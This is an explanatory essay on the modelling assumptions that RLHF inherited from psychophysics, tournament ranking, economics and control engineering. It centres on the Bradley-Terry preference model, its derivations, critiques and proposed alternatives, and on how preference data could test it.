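# Modelling assumptions that RLHF borrowed from other fields, and the evidence for their fit

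## What RLHF is and which fields its assumptions came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for good output but can find people who recognise the better of two outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF's modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) counts it as one component of post-training, the steps that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other main components are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems.

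Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical score, the reward. People usually give their judgements as choices, and converting these into numbers requires assumptions about how people choose, whether their choices are consistent with one another, and what the resulting numbers mean. Researchers first made most of these assumptions for other purposes, in psychophysics (the study of how people perceive physical quantities), tournament ranking, economics and control engineering.

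### The pipeline

Lambert offers two possible responses to a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt one tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says that panic is a normal reaction and suggests doing a single practice run, picking one or two points for the audience to remember, and then resting. There is no correct answer to check them against to decide which is better.

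Developers start with a language model that they have already fine-tuned to answer questions. They sample two responses to each of many prompts and show each pair to a human annotator, who picks the response they prefer. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this. Developers usually drop the strength rating before training and keep only which response the annotator chose.

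The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. To connect numbers with choices, developers need a preference model, meaning an assumed rule that links hidden scores to the probability of each choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

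P(annotator chooses B over A) = σ(score of B − score of A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of winning. If the warm response scores one point higher, its chance is 0.73, and at three points higher it is 0.95. Developers then adjust the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

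loss = −log σ(chosen score − rejected score)

When the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If the scores were the same but the annotator had chosen the blunt response, the difference would be −1 and the loss 1.31, and training would raise the blunt response's score relative to the warm one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change it.

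Finally, developers train the language model itself. In this role it is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy produces responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the notation of Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, put into words, the quantity to maximise is:

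average score − λ × (KL divergence of the policy from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a fitted estimate. On text unlike anything the annotators compared, it can give high scores to degenerate output, and without the penalty training would steer the policy towards that output. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/λ). With λ at 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the warm response's odds against the blunt one by e², or about 7.4. The trained policy therefore depends on how large the score differences are, as well as on which response scores higher.

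Direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) write the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities and train the policy directly on the comparisons, so they need no separate reward model. They use the same preference model and, as Rawat points out, still have the problem of whose judgements the comparisons combine.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick give the fullest account of where these ideas came from. They argue that RLHF merges three notions of how good something is. Costs come from control engineering, rewards from the psychology of animal learning, and preferences from philosophy and economics. Each field had its own reasons for treating its notion as a number, and those reasons do not automatically apply to RLHF.

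The ideas about preference are the oldest. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French handbook of reasoning, advised readers to weigh the good or evil of an outcome together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be measured on one scale of pleasure and pain, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* made these ideas quantitative. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then stated conditions under which a person's preferences can be described as maximising a single number.

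One line of research behind reinforcement learning began with experiments on how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. Another, on control, produced most of the mathematics. In the 1950s Richard Bellman and others worked out how to find the best course of action in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a fixed function assigns a reward at each step. By the 1980s researchers had combined this mathematics with trial-and-error learning to create modern reinforcement learning.

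An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can measure energy and get the same reading for the same behaviour every time, so "better" has a definite meaning and a best solution exists. Human preferences, by contrast, change with time and context, and Lambert and colleagues cite research showing that even the visual layout of the options affects what people choose. Bellman's methods for sequential decisions also have little use in the language setting, because developers usually treat the whole response as one action with one reward at the end. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that RLHF adopts reinforcement learning's optimisers without its guarantees.

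Lambert and colleagues divide the inherited premises into assumptions and presumptions. They use "assumption" to mean an explicit premise of some body of theory. Examples are that people's preferences and goals can all be quantified, that a higher measured reward corresponds to better behaviour, and that a reward-maximisation problem has an optimal solution. A presumption is a habit of practice that people rely on without a theory behind it. Examples are that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for representing human values, that a single model can represent many users once developers have pooled the users' judgements, and that the reward remains a suitable target even as preferences shift over time and context.

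A critic can ask whether annotation work meets a theorem's conditions. Habits have no stated conditions, so their failures are easier to overlook.

The history shows that the original justification for a premise may be missing in RLHF, but it does not show that the premise is badly wrong there. In later teaching, Lambert tells students that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF, while Lambert's textbook calls the Bradley-Terry formulas a useful approximation that often works well. Both statements can be true, because a model with false premises can still predict tolerably well, though how well has to be measured.

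Rawat gives a more economic history, tracing DPO back through models of repeated decisions to Daniel McFadden's work on consumer choice in the 1970s. In this account, the reward model is a binary logit, a standard economic model of choices between two options. This lineage is partly reassuring, because economists have spent decades cataloguing how logit models fail, which gives RLHF researchers a set of known problems to check for.

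### What changed when the assumptions moved

The Bradley-Terry model was first used to rate tournament players, and one of its applications to language models closely resembles that use. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who estimated players' strengths from tournament results in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. A tournament has a limited number of players, each plays many matches, and the analyst wants to rate those same players. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous language models, fits this pattern. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a study of the site with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model on average.

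When training a reward model, the "players" are individual responses, and each typically appears in a single comparison. N responses therefore give about N/2 comparisons, while rating N players separately takes at least on the order of N log N. The reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, which it can do only by treating similar texts similarly. This adds an assumption about the network to the one about people. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth true score, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the correct ones. Their proof assumes, and so cannot show, that a true score exists and that annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule.

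Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The rule is useful in economic forecasting. According to lecture slides from Stanford, McFadden used choice models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway before it was built. If the odds between car and bus stay the same when a train becomes available, a forecaster can add the train to a model of existing choices without re-estimating the whole model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the rule too restrictive, and say it remains in use because it is mathematically convenient. In RLHF, annotators compare two responses, and developers then use scores derived from these comparisons to rank everything the policy could write.

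Transitivity means that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Giving each option a single score guarantees this. It also takes fewer numbers. For n options, the Bradley-Terry model needs n−1, while a separate probability for every pair would need n(n−1)/2. A single score loses little information in a sport where one trait decides most matches. But responses to a prompt differ in accuracy, warmth, length and much else, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons.

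An engineer can define the goal as the total of the rewards at each step. Most RLHF research on robots and games assumes that a person watching a short clip of behaviour also judges it by that total, called the partial return. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that when a language model's whole response counts as one step, the total is a single score, so competing models of how people judge it make the same predictions. The choice of model matters again when people judge long sequences of actions.

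The engineer also chose the score, and so knows that it is worth maximising. In RLHF the score comes from how often people choose one response over another, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that these frequencies can misstate how much an improvement matters. If nine people in ten prefer a response with one fewer typing error, and nine in ten prefer a response without a dangerous medical mistake, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same value. Real datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to measure a frequency for that pair.

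| Assumption | Source field | What made it reasonable there | What differs in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry form | Tournament ranking, with a close relative in psychophysics | Each player has many matches, and the analyst rates only those players | Most responses appear in one comparison, and the reward model must score unseen ones |
| Transitivity | Sport and psychological measurement | One trait, such as playing strength, decides most outcomes | Responses differ in many qualities, and different qualities can decide different comparisons |
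| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Mathematical psychology and the economics of choice | It simplifies estimation and lets forecasters add new options | Scores from pairs serve to rank every response the policy could produce |
| One shared reward | Optimal control | One designer sets one objective | Developers pool many annotators; Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project where they agreed about 73% of the time |
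| Stable prior preferences | Economics of consumer choice | Buyers choose among familiar goods within a budget | Annotators judge unfamiliar texts under instructions, and wording and order can shift their answers |
| Summed reward | Optimal control | The engineer defines the goal as the total | People judge behaviour without seeing any rewards and may use another standard |
| A score fit to be maximised | Expected utility theory and optimal control | The objective is known or follows from stated conditions on preference | The score is an estimate from choices, and training pushes the policy towards its highest values |

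### Description, rule or convenience

People who dispute these assumptions are often arguing about different claims, because the same equation can serve as a description of people, a rule they ought to follow, or just a convenient loss function.

The Bradley-Terry model can be read as a description of how annotators choose, which experiments can show to be false. The *Conclusion* to Stanford's online textbook on learning from preferences takes this view when it warns that such modelling choices encode specific assumptions about human cognition, which may or may not hold in practice. On this reading, a reliable cycle in people's choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is direct evidence against the model.

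Other writers treat an assumption as a standard that people should meet. Decision theorists have long defended transitivity this way, arguing that a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has reason to reconsider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply this idea to annotation. They tested whether people would follow a chosen preference model more closely if the experimenters displayed the quantities it uses, trained people to apply it, or reworded the question. Displaying the quantities and training people both led people to follow the model closely, while rewording the question had weaker effects that depended on the setting. When subjects had to apply their training in a new domain, conformity to one of the preference models disappeared, perhaps because the task was tiring.

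Developers of language models already do something similar, but looser, when they give annotators written instructions about which qualities to prioritise. But the fact that people follow a rule is weak evidence that it captures what they care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their underlying goals. Outside an experiment, nobody knows those goals independently, so it is hard to tell whether an instruction has clarified a person's judgement or replaced it.

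The convenience reading requires much less. Kaufmann and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry model's closed-form formula, which makes training simple, among the reasons for its popularity. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which makes the Bradley-Terry loss one option among several. They propose an ordinary binary classifier as another and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. On this view, a cycle in human choices counts against the model only if it makes the trained system worse.

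That defence is sound when developers use the scores only to pick the best of several finished responses, since only the order matters. It is weaker for training with a KL penalty, where the sizes of the scores also matter. Doubling every score keeps the order the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, and stretching some gaps more than others changes which responses the policy tends to produce. Developers who rely on the sizes of the scores need a reason to trust them other than the convenience of the loss function.

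## The Bradley-Terry model of choice as a noisy reading of a score

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every option has a fixed hidden score, and that a judge perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The errors rarely change the outcome when two scores are far apart, but they make the choice nearly a coin toss when the scores are close. How often one option wins therefore indicates which score is higher and by how much.

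### One formula from several fields

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published this idea in 1927 as the law of comparative judgement. Thurstone wanted to measure impressions, such as how heavy an object feels, and proposed that the same object produces a slightly different impression each time a person meets it. The impressions scatter around a fixed value in a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A researcher can use how often people call one weight heavier than another to work out the gap between their fixed values. The method requires only comparisons, so Thurstone soon applied it to things with no physical measure, such as how strongly a statement supports capital punishment.

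In Zermelo's 1929 chess model, each player has a positive playing strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Zermelo estimated the strengths by finding the values that made a tournament's results most probable. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that paired comparison then saw little development for about a quarter of a century, until Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, Zermelo's fraction becomes the logistic formula that RLHF uses.

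In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a version of the model for any number of options. The chance that a person picks an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. With strengths of 6, 3 and 1, people pick the first option 60% of the time and the second 30%. If the third option is removed, the shares become 67% and 33%. The ratio stays at two to one because the rule has the property of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With only two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

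In McFadden's logit model, a buyer picks the option with the highest utility. Each option's utility has a random part, which stands for everything about the buyer and the occasion that the economist cannot observe. Economists call models of this kind random utility models.

### Deriving it from noise

Let A and B have scores a and b, and let a judge's impression of each be its score plus noise drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution. A draw from this distribution is at or below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If the two strengths are defined as u = e^a and v = e^b, the impression of A is at or below x with probability exp(−u e^(−x)), and the impression of B is at or below x with probability exp(−v e^(−x)).

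A wins when its impression takes some value x and B's impression falls below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over every x, gives:

P(A beats B) = ∫ u e^(−x) exp(−u e^(−x)) × exp(−v e^(−x)) dx

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(u + v) e^(−x)). If the factor in front were u + v instead of u, the whole expression would be the density of a Gumbel impression with strength u + v, and it would integrate to 1. The integral is therefore the ratio of the two factors:

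P(A beats B) = u / (u + v) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

In 1967, Thompson and Singh gave a psychological argument for the Gumbel distribution, which may otherwise look like a choice made to produce the Bradley-Terry model. They supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. The sensation follows a normal curve, as Thurstone assumed, if the mind averages the stimuli, but an extreme-value distribution if the mind registers only the strongest one. The best known of these distributions is the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Neither way of handling stimuli obviously describes an annotator reading two paragraphs of advice about a presentation.

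### Deriving it from odds

The statistician I. J. Good derived the formula in 1955 without any account of what happens in a judge's head. Good required odds to multiply along a chain:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

This is enough because we can pick any option R as a reference and define every option's score as the logarithm of its odds against R. If A and B have scores a and b, the odds of A over R are e^a, and the odds of R over B are e^(−b), because swapping the two sides inverts the odds. Multiplying along the chain from A through R to B gives odds of e^(a − b), so the log-odds of A over B are a − b.

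An intuitive argument supports the requirement. Suppose that A and C never meet, so an analyst compares them by their results against B. The analyst counts a win for A when A beats B and B beats C, a win for C when C beats B and B beats A, and otherwise no win for either. The ratio of A's wins to C's then equals the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Thomas Jech, who made this argument in 1983, called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

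The Bradley-Terry model can be derived in about two dozen ways. One starts by requiring that each player's expected number of wins match the number observed. Of all the probabilities that satisfy this, the Bradley-Terry ones have the greatest entropy, which roughly means that they build in the fewest further assumptions. This makes the model a sensible default when an analyst knows little else. But every derivation ends at the same formula, so the number of derivations is not evidence of whether annotators follow it.

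### What a 75% win rate implies

Suppose that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds multiply, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or a 90% chance that A wins, without any data comparing the two directly. In terms of scores, each gap is log 3, or about 1.10. The two gaps add up to 2.20, and σ(2.20) is 0.90.

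Thurstone's version adds up the gaps in the same way but uses the normal curve to convert them. That curve reaches 75% at 0.674 standard deviations, so the gap between A and C is 1.349, which converts to 91.1%. Extending the chain shows how the two versions slowly separate:

| Number of 75% steps between two options | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, equal normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
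| 2 | 90% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Statisticians call the curve that turns a score difference into a probability the link function. For ordinary data, the choice between the logistic and the normal link hardly matters, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and the normal link predicts 91.1%. Even if the two 75% figures were exact, it would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors. Developers can therefore choose the logistic curve because it is easier to compute. A good fit is also no evidence for Gumbel noise in particular, because a model with normal noise would usually fit about as well.

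The choice of link does matter for lopsided pairs. When two options are four steps apart, the weaker one wins about 1 time in 82 under the logistic link and about 1 time in 290 under the normal one. An option that wins 99.9% of the time is 6.3 steps ahead on the logistic scale but only 4.6 on the normal scale. The size of a large score gap therefore depends on the shape of the curve's tails, where there is little data to check the fit.

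Both versions also assume that the noise has the same spread for every option, and this assumption matters far more in the example. Thurstone's general law allowed each item its own spread, but the commonly used version sets them equal. Suppose the spread of people's impressions is three times as large for B as for A and C. The same two 75% results then imply that A beats C 99.9% of the time. If impressions of B do not vary at all, the figure drops to 83%. An annotator may well be less consistent about a long technical answer than about a short plain one.

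### From chess players to responses

A chess player's strength persists while performance varies from game to game, and over many games the variation averages out. In RLHF the response is a fixed text, so the variation has to come from the people reading it. Most responses are also compared only once. If each response had its own freely fitted score, the best fit to a single comparison would put the winner infinitely far above the loser, because every increase in the gap makes the observed result more probable. A tournament with many matches avoids this problem. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite estimates: however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other.

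Reward models avoid this by computing scores from the text. Sports statisticians had done something similar to rate teams that had played few games. In 1973 Springall made a player's score a weighted sum of known features, and in 1993 De Soete and Winsberg replaced the weighted sum with flexible curves. Fang and colleagues describe a framework in which a score has two parts, one specific to the item and one that a neural network computes from the item's features. The reward model in RLHF is the case where the item-specific part is zero.

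A reward model therefore cannot record that a particular response is better than its features indicate. If its network represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one almost identically, the two proofs get almost the same score, no matter how many annotators could tell them apart. A chess rating does not have this limitation because it depends only on the player's results.

### How the model entered deep reinforcement learning

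Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for later RLHF work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. To learn a reward from these choices, they assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" justifies its choice rule in a few sentences. It notes that the rule follows the Bradley-Terry model and is a special case of the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and it compares the rule to the Elo ratings used in chess. A difference in predicted reward predicts which clip a person will choose, just as a difference in Elo points predicts who will win a game. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to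 1, one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points. The comparison makes the formula easy to understand, but it gives no evidence that people comparing clips of robots choose according to that formula.

Christiano and colleagues changed the rule in one respect to suit human judges. The logistic curve implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better, but in practice they still make some. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability then never rises above 95%, and in the example above A would beat C 88% of the time. The change also limits the effect of a mistaken click. If the person picks a clip that the reward model scores ten points below the other, the loss is about 3 with the allowance for random answers and 10 without it. The standard loss for language models has no such allowance.

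Fifteen minutes to five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough for the method to learn most of the tasks. But this is evidence for the whole pipeline, and the choice rule is only one part of it.

### The defence by Sun, Shen and Ton

According to Sun and colleagues, the early RLHF papers never stated what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. The ICLR version of their work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), offers a justification for the model and also argues that developers can do without it.

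The justification starts from three assumptions about annotation. First, each response to a prompt has a single true score. Second, each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. Third, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution, as it does when the biases are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread. Under these assumptions, the only uncertainty about a choice is which annotator receives the pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share of annotators who would choose each response. Sun and colleagues point out that the formula also follows if the randomness comes from the act of comparing rather than from the annotators.

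Next come the conditions under which a neural network can learn the scores:

- The true score is a smooth function of an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the prompt and response.
- The comparisons rarely involve pairs where one side is almost certain to win.
- The network has enough layers, with limits on the size and number of its weights.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

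Under these conditions the network's score differences, like its predicted probabilities, approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

The theorem guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. The main term in its error bound scales as the number of comparisons raised to a negative power, which gets closer to zero as the embedding gets longer. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers and moderate values for the theorem's other constants (a smoothness of 2 and a tail constant of 1), the power is about −0.004. Halving the term would take about 2^251 times as many comparisons. The bound has to hold for the hardest function that meets the theorem's conditions, and real scores may be far easier to learn. In that case, however, the theorem does not explain why reward models work with the tens of thousands of comparisons that developers have.

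#### Getting the order right

The second part of the defence argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. They can therefore replace the logistic curve with the weaker assumption that annotators identify the better response at least half the time, and more reliably as the true gap between the responses grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases of this assumption.

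They prove that a reward model that matches the annotators' choices closely enough must also match the true order on most pairs. With the most favourable constants, a model that matched 99% of the labels would be guaranteed to order only 60% of pairs correctly, minus a further allowance for pairs that annotators find hard. Real annotators disagree with one another on far more than 1% of pairs.

A simpler argument supports the same conclusion when data are unlimited. If annotators pick the better response more often than not on every pair, then the best prediction of their choice is always the better response, whatever the shape of the curve. The argument does not extend to the sizes of the scores.

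As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's reward. Developers can use any standard classification method, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss requires a model that scores both responses and subtracts one score from the other. But the classifier does not account for the opponent's strength. A good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a poor answer that lost to a mediocre one, so the method relies on having enough data for differences in opponent strength to average out.

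#### The experiments

The 12,000-plus runs covered six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The runs also differed in sampling method, amount and quality of annotation, type of reward model and random seed. Existing "golden" reward models replaced human annotators, supplying the true scores as well as labels with added errors. To test a trained reward model, Sun and colleagues had it pick the best of 500 responses and checked how much the golden score improved.

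The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, including at every dataset size between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. When Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and the Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators made errors according to a logistic curve, so they followed the Bradley-Terry rule, yet the Bradley-Terry loss still came second in most settings. The right choice rule evidently does not guarantee the best ranking from limited, noisy data. Because the annotators followed the rule, the experiments cannot show how well either method works with people who break it. The experiments also measured only the quality of the top pick, so they do not show which method is better when the sizes of the scores matter.

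Sun and colleagues also questioned comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label. If the scores follow a normal curve and annotators are of middling reliability, about 67% of the labels are correct, rising to 84% when the variance of the scores is ten times larger. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the score gaps, and it improved the reward models, most of all where responses to the same prompt were similar. A golden reward model can score any two texts, but a person may struggle to judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation. In the theorem above, the bound on errors in the score gap also gets worse for lopsided pairs, so wider gaps make labels more reliable about order but less informative about the size of the gap.

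### Letting the data choose the curve

Other researchers keep the hidden score but don't assume the link function is known. Fang and colleagues show that strong stochastic transitivity still holds as long as the choice probability depends on the score difference through some increasing curve. In the example, this means A must beat C at least 75% of the time, while the logistic curve gives exactly 90%.

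*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) fits the curve and the policy together. Like DPO, it works backwards from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In that policy, the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability rises linearly with its score, so the difference between two responses' log-ratios is proportional to the difference between their scores. DPO puts the difference in log-ratios through the logistic curve, while Kallus allows any increasing curve.

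A free curve cannot compensate for every change to the scores, because chains of comparisons constrain the gaps between them. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and stretching some gaps more than others would break this equality. Kallus proves that, with at least three possible responses and sufficiently varied comparisons, the data determine the scores up to their overall scale. A fixed limit on KL divergence then determines the scale. In the running example, the rate at which A beats C reveals the shape of the curve.

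Kallus tested three versions of the method on simulated choices. One alternates between fitting an increasing curve and improving the policy, another estimates the curve by smoothing nearby data points, and the third ranks pairs against other pairs and needs no curve. The simulated judges' choice probabilities followed the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. With no shift, this is the Bradley-Terry model. At the largest shift, judges barely respond to moderate differences in score but respond sharply to larger ones, so if they chose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they would choose A over C 99.9% of the time.

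On a small artificial problem with 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well when there was no shift. DPO's results got worse as the shift grew, and the smoothing version had the highest reward throughout. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts, DPO again got worse. The two versions that estimate a curve became unstable, and the pairs-of-pairs version was the steadiest of the three. This experiment was repeated only four times, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively. It is also unclear whether human judgements depart from the logistic curve by nearly this much.

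In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) avoid estimating the link function. Their algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, generates behaviour from the old and new versions, and asks judges which is better. If the majority prefers the new version, the policy moves in that direction; otherwise it moves the opposite way. The method assumes only that the link function is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that under these conditions the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, up to an error that depends on how well judges can tell two policies apart.

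This guarantee requires new comparisons at every step, and halving the part of the error that comes from the limited number of votes takes sixteen times as many votes. Majority votes can also mislead when judges see one example at a time, because a policy that is slightly better on most occasions and disastrous on a few can win the vote despite a lower average. Zhang and Ying reduce this risk by having judges compare whole batches, but they acknowledge that people may not be able to average over large batches.

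### Scores as distributions

The noise in the Bradley-Terry model has the same shape for every response, so the model cannot represent the difference between a response that everyone finds decent and one that divides opinion. Suppose that half of annotators would rate the warm reply to the nervous presenter 9 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 3, while everyone rates the blunt reply 5. The warm reply averages 6 but beats the blunt one only half the time. A third reply that everyone rates 6 would beat the blunt one every time.

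*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a method that can represent this difference, the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model. The model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the second's. If the ratings were continuous and their distributions were Gumbels that differed only in location, this would be the Bradley-Terry model.

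The method improved accuracy modestly. With the same 32-billion-parameter language model, switching back to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by between 1.1% and 2.1% on each benchmark. The researchers then added labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, which tie the ratings to absolute quality. With these labels, the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Scores on some benchmarks dropped slightly, which the researchers attributed to errors in their partly automated labelling.

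Whole-number ratings also cause a problem because they can tie, and the formula counts only strict wins. If the model assigns probability 1 to a rating of 7 for both responses, it gives each zero chance of beating the other, and training on that pair pushes their ratings apart even if annotators are evenly split. To score a response, the method averages its nine ratings, so the warm reply that divides opinion and the third reply that everyone rates 6 get the same reward.

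## What preference data can and cannot refute

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often people will choose one response over another, so their choices can refute it only if the data could contain a pattern that the model rules out. The comparisons that developers usually collect for RLHF cannot contain such a pattern, because each response appears in only one comparison. To test the model, researchers need data with responses that appear in more than one comparison.

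### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct way to test the assumption is to check one of its consequences. In the earlier example, where A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, researchers can collect judgements of A against C to see whether A wins the predicted 90%. A true rate of 80% would count against the Bradley-Terry model, and a true rate below 50% would count against every model in which the higher-scoring response wins at least half the time.

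Researchers can also fit rival models to some of the judgements and compare how well they predict the rest. This shows which model predicts better, though both may predict poorly. Disagreement between annotators limits accuracy. If they split 75 to 25 on a pair, no model can correctly predict more than 75% of the individual votes on it.

If three-quarters of the votes favour A over B, each annotator may waver between them, or three-quarters of the annotators may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The pooled votes look the same either way, but asking the same people again distinguishes the two explanations. It therefore tests Sun and colleagues' assumption that each annotator's choice is fixed, although the Bradley-Terry formula could still hold if that assumption failed.

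Researchers can simulate judges who break the assumption in a known way, as Kallus did. This can tell them how much damage such a violation would do, but not whether real people commit it.

Finally, researchers can train systems under different assumptions and measure which system performs better. This comparison is closest to what developers care about, but the result depends on the whole pipeline, and a false assumption may do no harm on the tasks the researchers happened to choose.

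### Why one judgement per pair tests nothing

Suppose developers collect 50,000 prompts with two responses each, and one annotator judges each pair. Scoring every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 would match every label, whichever responses the annotators chose.

More votes on the same pairs would not help. If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer the warm reply to the nervous presenter, a score gap of log 3 reproduces that rate exactly. If only 40 had preferred it, a gap of −0.41 would have done so. The model makes a testable prediction only when comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. The number of independent predictions is:

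pairs compared − responses + separate groups of linked responses

A single triple gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which is the 90% prediction above. For the 50,000 unconnected pairs, the formula gives 50,000 − 100,000 + 50,000 = 0.

In practice, a network computes the scores from the text, so they cannot be set freely, and the network's predictions can be wrong on new pairs. Developers can check, for example, whether responses with a predicted 90% chance of winning win 90% of the time. But a failure could come from an overconfident network as easily as from a wrong preference model. If the predictions are accurate, that supports the combination of network and preference model, for the kinds of pairs in the test set.

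### What a dataset needs

The page-design experiment in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) has the right structure. For each of five reference designs, people compared five candidate layouts in all ten possible pairs, choosing the layout in each pair that was closer to the reference. Each set of five layouts gives 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 independent predictions to test. The researchers also included pairs in which one layout was empty, to catch people who clicked at random.

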